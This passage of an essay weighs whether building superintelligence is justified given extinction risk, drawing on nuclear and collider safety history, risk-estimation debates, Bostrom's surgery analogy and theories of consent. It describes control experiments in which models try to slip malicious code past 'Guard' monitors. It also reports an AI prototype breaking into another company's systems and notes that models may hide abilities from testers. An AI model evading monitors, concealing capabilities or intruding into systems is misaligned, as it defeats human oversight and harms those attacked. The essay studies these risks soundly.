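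The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that all models of a certain kind are lethal and a 98 percent chance that none are. The total risk after 35 releases is then still 2 percent, and the first harmless model is good evidence that the rest will be harmless. The real situation probably lies between these extremes. A harmless model offers some reassurance about similar models, but developers keep making more capable ones, and the danger comes mainly from abilities that earlier models lacked. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, imagined a worried young researcher telling a policymaker that civilisation is playing Russian roulette with an unknown number of chambers and bullets, and that the gun fires every few months.

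### Trinity

Physicists faced a possible risk to everyone in 1942, when about eight of them met in Berkeley and Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat started such reactions, and they produced energy faster than it escaped, the fire might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, described what followed in John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer reported the danger to Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", which soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

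Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a 1946 report. Hot air loses energy as radiation, and they found that it would always lose more than the nuclear reactions supplied. Where they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, added that further research was needed, and released it. The parallel isn't exact, because the 1946 report appeared a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, and Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain on the day of the test.

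The report contains no probability of catastrophe. The famous number comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and later writers give versions of it that differ by up to a factor of 100. The physicist Adrian Kent writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives one in three million. The historian James Hershberg, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, gives three in ten million, while Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000.

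Kent couldn't see how any meaningful calculation would produce a figure of three in a million. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had written in the 1970s that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. But Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected the interview, and infers that Compton did regard three in a million as about the limit of what was acceptable in a war against Nazi Germany. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the figure that troubled Häggström.

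### The particle colliders

The next well-documented case began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it consumed the Earth. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but his comments prompted many questions from the press. Brookhaven then commissioned a report from four physicists, including Wilczek. They concluded that theory firmly excluded the disaster and that there was no reason to delay.

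The panel also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The Moon's survival sets an upper limit on the danger, though the limit depends on assumptions about how strangelets would form and move. A group at the European laboratory CERN made a similar argument from the observed rate of exploding stars. Its main result was that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was below two in 100 million.

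Kent converted these limits into expected deaths. With six billion people alive, CERN's limit allowed for up to 120, and the Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. In an earlier version of its paper, the panel had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The experienced scientists in the CERN group overlooked how small risks add up when they claimed that their result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. Their limit was two in 100 million for every ten years, and 500 million years contains 50 million such periods. Multiplying the two gives one, so the limit was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

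Kent didn't think the collider was dangerous, and he accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing. After he criticised the panel's reassuring remarks about the limits, the panel withdrew them and relied on theory instead. But he was troubled that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the original paper, and that as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised one. He also tried to work out what risk limit would be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards. Even placing no value on future generations, he arrived at about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of catastrophe per year, or an average of six deaths every million years in a population of six billion. A critic could fairly call that standard extreme, since society tolerates vastly more deaths on the roads, but it shows how far the physicists' idea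 of safety was from the standards that officials apply elsewhere.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a tiny estimate may offer little reassurance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a probability of disaster, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

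P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so the real risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

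Serious flaws are more common than that example assumes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all medical journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A physicist there had described the chance of disaster as below 10⁻⁴⁰, but if the chance of an error in the safety assessment is between one in 100 and one in ten, almost all of the remaining risk comes from that possible error.

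This reasoning is weakest on the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. A mistake in a proof that the Earth is safe does not make its destruction likely, and a physicist may think the danger absurd on other grounds. Ord and colleagues accept that a second, independent argument reduces the risk, because both would have to be wrong. Kent had made a related recommendation in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that a devil's advocate look for flaws in the case for safety.

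For AI, this correction matters only to developers who say the risk is negligible. It can raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but it hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent.

### The Compton constant

Engineers in other dangerous industries work to numerical limits. Engels and colleagues report that the United States requires fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. These limits aren't directly comparable to a limit on extinction risk, because most such accidents would leave nearly everyone in the country unharmed. But a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is about 1 percent per year, roughly a hundred times the limit for core damage.

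Engels and colleagues proposed in April 2025 that researchers estimate a similar number for AI, the Compton constant, which they define as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, urged companies to calculate it before releasing such systems. He put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 percent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

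Their own experiments show how far off such a calculation is. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to detect or stop a "Houdini". In one game, the Houdini hides a malicious change in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. They then estimated how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones, including through a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. When the strongest model was 400 points ahead on a scale borrowed from chess, where such a lead means winning about ten games in eleven, the estimated success rate of supervision was 51.7 percent in a debating game, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other three.

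These figures are discouraging, but they come from simplified games played by models that researchers had told to misbehave, so they don't measure the chance of losing control of a real system. Konopinski's team could rely on well-established physics and deliberately exaggerate the danger at each uncertain step. There is no comparable theory of what an advanced AI will do, so a Compton constant calculated today would mostly reflect its assumptions. Calculating one could still be useful if it forced developers to publish those assumptions.

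### Current estimates and their critics

Most current estimates of the risk are opinions. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, including outcomes in which people survive but no longer control their future. The survey dates from 2024, before the most capable current models existed.

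In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming than the survey's similar percentage, because it covers a shorter period and a narrower outcome.

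Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 percent. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so an event could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also cite a forecasting tournament in which the median specialist estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was about 3 percent, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38 percent.

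Individual estimates range even more widely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the odds of "doom" at 99 percent or higher, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, considers them negligible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people mean different things by "doom" and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of this discussion, and that journalists treated Hubinger's number as authoritative because they assume that the people who build a technology know best what it will do. He thinks the right response is to challenge this framing rather than offer a lower number. He is right that skill at training models doesn't make anyone an expert on the fate of civilisation, but his suspicion of the industry is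 less persuasive as an explanation of the numbers. Alexander points out that independent academics are about as worried as company staff, and that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, argued in 2023 that the more urgent danger was unreliable AI in very wide use, including by criminals and propagandists, and that AI could do serious harm without being superintelligent. His argument is more a disagreement about priorities than a defence of the developers, because the risks he describes would also fall on people who never agreed to them.

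The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from records of other houses, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no established theory, so any estimate rests on personal judgement alone. A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extremely rare events.

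This is a good reason not to write Hubinger's 10 percent into a law or treat the difference between 5 and 15 percent as meaningful, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. If nobody can estimate the probability, then the developers deciding whether to go ahead can't show that it is low.

### Who has to prove what?

Häggström holds that developers must convincingly show, before deployment, that the risk is small, and he thinks they have failed to do so. They test models for dangerous abilities under safety frameworks they wrote themselves, but no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. A sufficiently capable model might also hide its abilities from the testers. And a company has to run a model internally to test it, which is itself a risk, as OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face later showed.

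Aaronson replied in 2023 by asking who had given earlier generations the right to unleash the printing press, electric power or the car. He also argued that the campaigners who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s believed they were saving the world, but in his view increased its reliance on fossil fuels and so helped to cause the climate crisis. If every inventor had to prove safety first, people would lose many benefits and might face other dangers for longer. Aaronson added that ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody. That was a reasonable argument for keeping the chatbots of early 2023, but it is weak evidence about the safety of much more capable systems.

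It would also be unfair to make developers disprove every story in which a new machine destroys the world, because anyone can invent such a story and nobody can disprove them all. Critics should therefore first have to show that the danger is worth taking seriously. For AI, the developers have largely done this themselves. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 he, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they can hardly ask the public to prove that the danger is real.

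Nobody can show that a risk is zero, so AI developers should have to meet some other standard of proof. Kent's proposal for physics offers a workable one. It says that people should agree on an acceptable limit before an experiment, that researchers should investigate well in advance whether it can be met, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in the project. This would have prevented the Brookhaven panel from deciding, after seeing its own results, that one in 10,000 was comfortable. AI developers could at least stop setting their own limits, even though they could not meet one anywhere near Kent's today.

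### Is it wrong to gamble if the gun is empty?

Suppose a developer's leaders believe their next system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and they build it. Suppose also that the true risk is zero, because of some fact about such systems that nobody has discovered. This is plausible. Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and Anthropic has kept building more capable models, while LeCun may be right that the danger is negligible. If Kent has understood Compton correctly, Compton was in a similar position in 1945, when he accepted a risk of nearly three in a million that, according to Bethe, did not exist.

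Nobody was in danger in such a case, so the developer can't be faulted for raising other people's chance of death, but its leaders may still deserve blame. A man who fires at a stranger, believing that one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded, has acted terribly even if all ten are empty, because he was willing to kill and only luck kept the stranger safe. Similarly, under many legal systems, someone who puts sugar in a rival's tea, thinking it is arsenic, can be guilty of attempted murder.

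Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the conclusion for AI companies in its headline. That conclusion follows unless the leaders have a good reason for going ahead. They might sincerely believe that humanity would face a greater risk if they stopped, in which case they are not gambling with other people's lives as the gunman is. But the reason has to be as serious as the risk they believe they are taking. A leader who expects a 10 percent chance of extinction and goes ahead for profit or prestige is to blame, whatever the true risk is.

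Leaders can deserve blame for their ignorance as well as for what they believe. Someone who fires a gun at a stranger without checking whether it is loaded is reckless, even if it never occurred to them that it might be. Judging leaders only by their beliefs would seem to favour those who avoid thinking about the danger. A company could protect itself by never asking its staff for estimates, and a researcher who gave an honest number would be creating evidence against the employer. LeCun, who now runs an AI company, does not believe he is gambling with humanity. If he turned out to be wrong, his blame would depend on how seriously he had examined the evidence that worried Hinton.

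## Can the benefits justify the risk to those who bear it?

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Russell, who wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI, told AFP at a summit in New Delhi that he fears an unregulated race between companies could end in human extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

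Russell and others have compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison because someone who survives Russian roulette has gained nothing by playing. Bostrom thinks that building superintelligence is more like operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and who could gain many years of life if it succeeds. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that served human interests would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

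If he is right, developers can say they are offering a treatment to the same people they endanger. This is the most serious version of the appeal to benefit, because it doesn't rely on risking some people's lives for other people's convenience.

### How much risk is a longer life worth?

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07 percent, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

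Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and launching raises it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

If a cure for ageing gave survivors another 1,400 years, even a launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140. The result depends heavily on that cure. If survivors gained only 20 years, they would have 60 left instead of 40, and a launch would raise life expectancy only if the risk of killing everyone were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

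Bostrom also allows for life to get better as well as longer. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life before and after, the limit becomes

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life became twice as good, for example, the limit in the 20-year case would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

### Launching now or later

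A heart patient may do better to wait for a safer operation, and developers could likewise wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant fraction *g* every year. Writing *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If this is zero or less, it is best to launch immediately. Otherwise, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). After that point, another year of waiting causes more harm through ordinary deaths than it prevents by improving safety.

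Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's models then give the following results:

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
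| The same discount, and life after launch is ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| The same discount, life twice as good, and some aversion to gambling with one's lifespan | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting favours a later launch here because it shrinks the value of distant centuries, while an early death still counts almost in full. The better life would be after launch, the more people lose by waiting. The last row reflects that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

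The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast or very slow. Under the assumptions in the last row, it is 11 months if the risk falls by 99 percent a year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay is 4.4 years, about half as long as at 10 percent, because waiting achieves so little.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore suggests building it quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret programmes or less careful countries. But during his preferred pause, the system already exists inside a company. OpenAI's prototype was at that stage when it broke into Hugging Face, so the plan depends on developers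 containing such systems much better than they have so far.

The model also overstates the number of people who would die during a short delay by a factor of about three. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual total is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply with age. Correcting this would favour waiting longer.

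### One gamble, different people

Averages also hide large differences between people. In the 20-year case, someone with *L* years left gains from a launch only if the risk is below 1 − *L*/(*L* + 20). That limit is 29 percent for a young person with 50 years left and 71 percent for an old person with eight.

At a risk of 30 percent, the young person's life expectancy falls from 50 years to 49, while the old person's rises from eight to almost 20. In a population where 76 percent of people have 50 years left and 24 percent have eight, the launch would raise the average from 40 years to 42 but leave more than three-quarters of people worse off. This conflict between young and old is sharpest when the promised gains are modest. If success meant 1,400 more years for everyone, the young person would gain at any risk up to 96 percent and the old person at any risk up to 99 percent, so the conflict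 would almost disappear.

Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He adds that many moral views give extra weight to the worst off, which would favour launching even sooner. Someone might reply that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life, while a child has not. Bostrom thinks this idea comes from the frailty and loneliness that often accompany old age today, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they may risk a child's life to extend their own.

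### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom's paper dismayed Häggström, who had compared OpenAI's chief executive to a reckless taxi driver. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström first objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work had helped persuade many people, including Häggström, that extinction is so terrible partly because it would prevent all future generations from existing. Unlike a heart patient's death in surgery, a failed launch would leave nobody alive.

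Even a modest concern for later generations would lengthen the wait considerably. In the first row of the table, people launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent, and can expect to live about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of that expected lifespan for people not yet born, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent.

It is uncertain how much people care about future generations. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Another replied that birth rates are falling and emissions are still rising, and cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its simplest form. But people can think extinction is extremely bad without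 thinking it is uniquely bad, and giving up a tenth of a 910-year life is a fairly small sacrifice.

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He suspects most ordinary people would think it mad to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people may find such long lives hard to imagine. But it would be paternalistic to overrule them for that reason, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of humanity should agree before anyone launches. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, similarly argued in the discussion that Bostrom treats the timing of the operation as a matter for a social planner and leaves out the patient's own preferences.

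Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that an analysis of the trade-offs could inform it. He sees a concern for existing people alone as one component of a more complex moral view, and he wanted to study that component separately. He would not defend it as the correct view. The paper states that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Häggström calls such a reservation a "deniability clause". That is a little harsh, since philosophers often work out the consequences of a view they only partly accept. However, the paper's abstract states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery, not Russian roulette, and a hurried policymaker could easily take that as Bostrom's considered judgement.

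Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of extinction could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies. The formula then gives the same answer for a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as for one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second launch mass murder, yet its survivors could at least have children and rebuild, so it is hard to see why the first should be acceptable.

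Bostrom has replied that his simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether a risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that a launch only 3 percent of people survived would be very unequal in its outcome. The point about inequality is reasonable, but a developer can't rely much on the distinction between killing and allowing, because it would itself be building and launching the system.

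The formula also makes the benefits look much more certain than they are. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing or whether the treatments would reach everyone. Suppose only one survivor in 100 gets a 1,400-year life and the rest live for 40 years as before. The average for survivors is still 53.6 years, so a risk of up to 25 percent is acceptable under the formula, even though 99 percent of survivors would have risked death without gaining any years. Medical researchers might also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

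### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers the benefit of higher incomes rather than longer lives. In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep its new wealth.

An extra year of AI therefore raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and takes away 1 percent of everyone's expected future. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes that it is now worth about six times as much. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, this ratio rises by one each time income grows by a factor of about 2.7. It takes 40 years to rise from six to ten, by which time people are 55 times richer, but the chance that anyone survives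 that long is about 67 percent.

If instead each doubling of income is worth half as much as the one before, the ratio reaches ten after about four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction. The acceptable risk therefore ranges from 4 percent to 33 percent depending on a fairly technical assumption about the value of money. As Bostrom notes, Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI reduces mortality as well as raising incomes. This is plausible, because people who are already rich gain little from more money but would still benefit from living longer.

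Jones's calculation shows that economic growth alone is a weak justification for a large risk of extinction, at least if extra wealth soon adds little to people's well-being. But his planner, like Bostrom's, adds everyone's well-being together and chooses whatever has the largest expected total. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks this way of thinking is dangerous inside AI companies.

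In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being across all beings that can feel. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, replacing humans with AIs might produce the largest sum. Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that discusses a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. He fears that utilitarian staff might accept a risk of human extinction to keep such a future possible, and calls their influence an insider threat.

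The evidence that many staff think this way is thin. Hendrycks relies partly on one researcher's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. He also points to personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. His criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, which considers only the interests of existing people and deliberately leaves out those of AIs.

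Hendrycks identifies a benefit that cannot justify the risk to those who bear it. A person who dies in an AI catastrophe gains nothing from the happiness of the machines that come afterwards. His own proposal, Eigenism, is that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. That would protect humans from replacement by AIs, but it could also let developers give less weight to the safety of third parties. A developer in California is more closely connected to its customers than to a farmer in Malawi who has never used a computer.

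### Is a good average enough?

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if some affected person could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time instead of adding people's gains together. One person's death outweighs a mild headache for each of ten million others, because no individual with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong.

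This is harder to apply to risks, as Endörfer shows with the example of air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will probably be hurt. On the ex ante view, which judges people's prospects beforehand, each person has only a tiny complaint, and flying is permissible. But somebody will almost certainly lose an arm or worse, and on the ex post view that person's complaint is stronger than any passenger's wish to travel, so flying is wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation.

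The legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that contractualism can deal with risk at all. If one person's serious injury always outweighs small benefits to many others, the problem of paralysis returns. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), she concludes that societies can regulate ordinary risks only by making the trade-offs that contractualists reject, in which the number of people who benefit matters.

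The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) discusses in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If life with a paralysed leg is worth eight on a scale of ten, the risky vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99. This makes it the better choice for each child, so Frick thinks doctors should use it on all of them, although about 1,000 will die. The doctors could tell the parents of a child who died that they had done what was best for that child.

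Rüger replies with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the others of heavy glass. Someone must choose whether the villain shoots the hostage in the ordinary box, who will die, or the other 25, who will survive with disfiguring injuries. If everyone can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that this person must live. But suppose the glass is painted so that nobody knows who is in which box. If full health is worth 10 and a disfigured life 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On Frick's view, the person in the ordinary box should now die. Rüger finds it absurd that painting the glass could make such a difference.

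Bostrom's surgery is much like the risky vaccine. If a launch raises everyone's life expectancy, Frick's reasoning seems to support launching, and this is probably the best moral defence a developer could offer. When a launch helps some people and hurts others, the ex ante view can be surprisingly permissive. In the 20-year case with a 40 percent risk, the young person loses eight expected years, while the old person gains almost nine. If complaints are measured in expected years, the old person's complaint against not launching is stronger than the young person's complaint against launching. The launch would then be permissible, even though the young outnumber the old by about three to one and average life expectancy falls from 40 years to 36.

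The ex post view also fits extinction badly, though it might seem more protective. Endörfer gives a complaint full weight only when it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. If a launch has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a 90 percent chance of killing nobody, contractualists of this kind may therefore discount the complaint. It would be very odd if ten people under a flight path could veto air travel while eight billion people had only a discounted complaint against extinction. Many people will certainly die of cancer without superintelligence, so a supporter of the launch could also claim full weight for their complaints.

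One possible reply is that those two groups have different kinds of complaint. A developer that declines to build superintelligence fails to save the cancer patients, whereas a developer whose system kills everyone has killed people. Most people think killing is much harder to justify than failing to save, and contractualists can agree. Jussi Suikkanen, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, responds differently, by counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live under. On his view, a 10 percent chance of death would be a heavy burden for each person even if nobody died.

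### Fair exchanges of risk

In 1972, the American legal scholar George Fletcher argued that who should pay when a risky activity injures someone depends on whether the risk was reciprocal. Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks, so Fletcher would not make either pay for a collision unless one had been careless. A pilot also endangers people on the ground, who do nothing comparable in return, so he would make the pilot pay if the plane fell on them, even if nobody was at fault.

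Like the pilot above the houses, AI developers impose a risk on people who don't impose a similar risk on them. The developers' own staff would also die in an extinction, as the pilot would in a crash, but sharing a danger doesn't make it reciprocal if only one side created it. However, Fletcher's principle is about compensation, which no one could receive after an extinction.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson goes further and asks when people may impose a risk at all. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risks by others. In his view, this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic can meet this condition, because even a pedestrian who never drives depends on ambulances and deliveries, and the same rules protect everyone on the road.

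Hansson's condition requires more than a rise in average life expectancy. The farmer in Malawi must also be able to expect a benefit from the system that puts the farmer's life at risk. Bostrom could reply that poor people have the most to gain from superintelligence, and that it would be unfair to give every healthy person in a rich country a veto. That reply is strong if the benefits reach the poor. But Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, which suggests that medical advances do not spread evenly.

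A developer could try to meet Hansson's condition by binding itself, before it launched anything, to share its treatments and wealth. This would make the exchange fairer, but only for people who survived to receive their share. If the risk were 40 percent, the young person in the 20-year case would lose eight years of life expectancy even with a guaranteed share of the benefits.

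## Can eight billion people consent?

A surgeon needs a patient's consent for a risky operation, even if the surgeon can show that it would lengthen the patient's life. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, which raises the questions of whether developers also need consent and how they could get it from about eight billion people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines the term as consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi medical experiments, called the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". Under one legal standard, a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, but not everything known about a disease. The patient should understand this information and must be free to refuse. People who join a medical trial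 can leave at any time.

Even developers don't know what a superintelligence would do, which makes it hard for the public to understand the risk but doesn't by itself rule out consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think a patient can validly consent to a treatment they understand poorly, provided they know how poorly they understand it. The public could likewise consent to an uncertain risk if developers were frank about the uncertainty. But people can't weigh the dangers of a system that a company is testing in secret.

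Refusal has to meet a much lower standard than agreement. If a patient turns down a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding, doctors still may not force it on them.

### A veto for everyone

Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong model for large engineering projects. If every affected person has a patient's right to refuse, one refusal stops the project. If they don't, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

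Giving everyone a veto would in practice be a ban. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03 percent. Some people would refuse out of spite or to hold out for payment.

Banning a project that might kill everyone is less absurd than banning a bridge, because the ban wouldn't disrupt ordinary life. But giving everyone a veto would also let one healthy person deny a cure to millions of dying people. The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius, who defends a form of collective consent, doesn't think a person's veto should always prevail. He thinks that if some people could survive only by using a piece of land, an owner with no real interest in it could not rightly refuse. Häggström also concedes that requiring literally everyone's consent would be too much.

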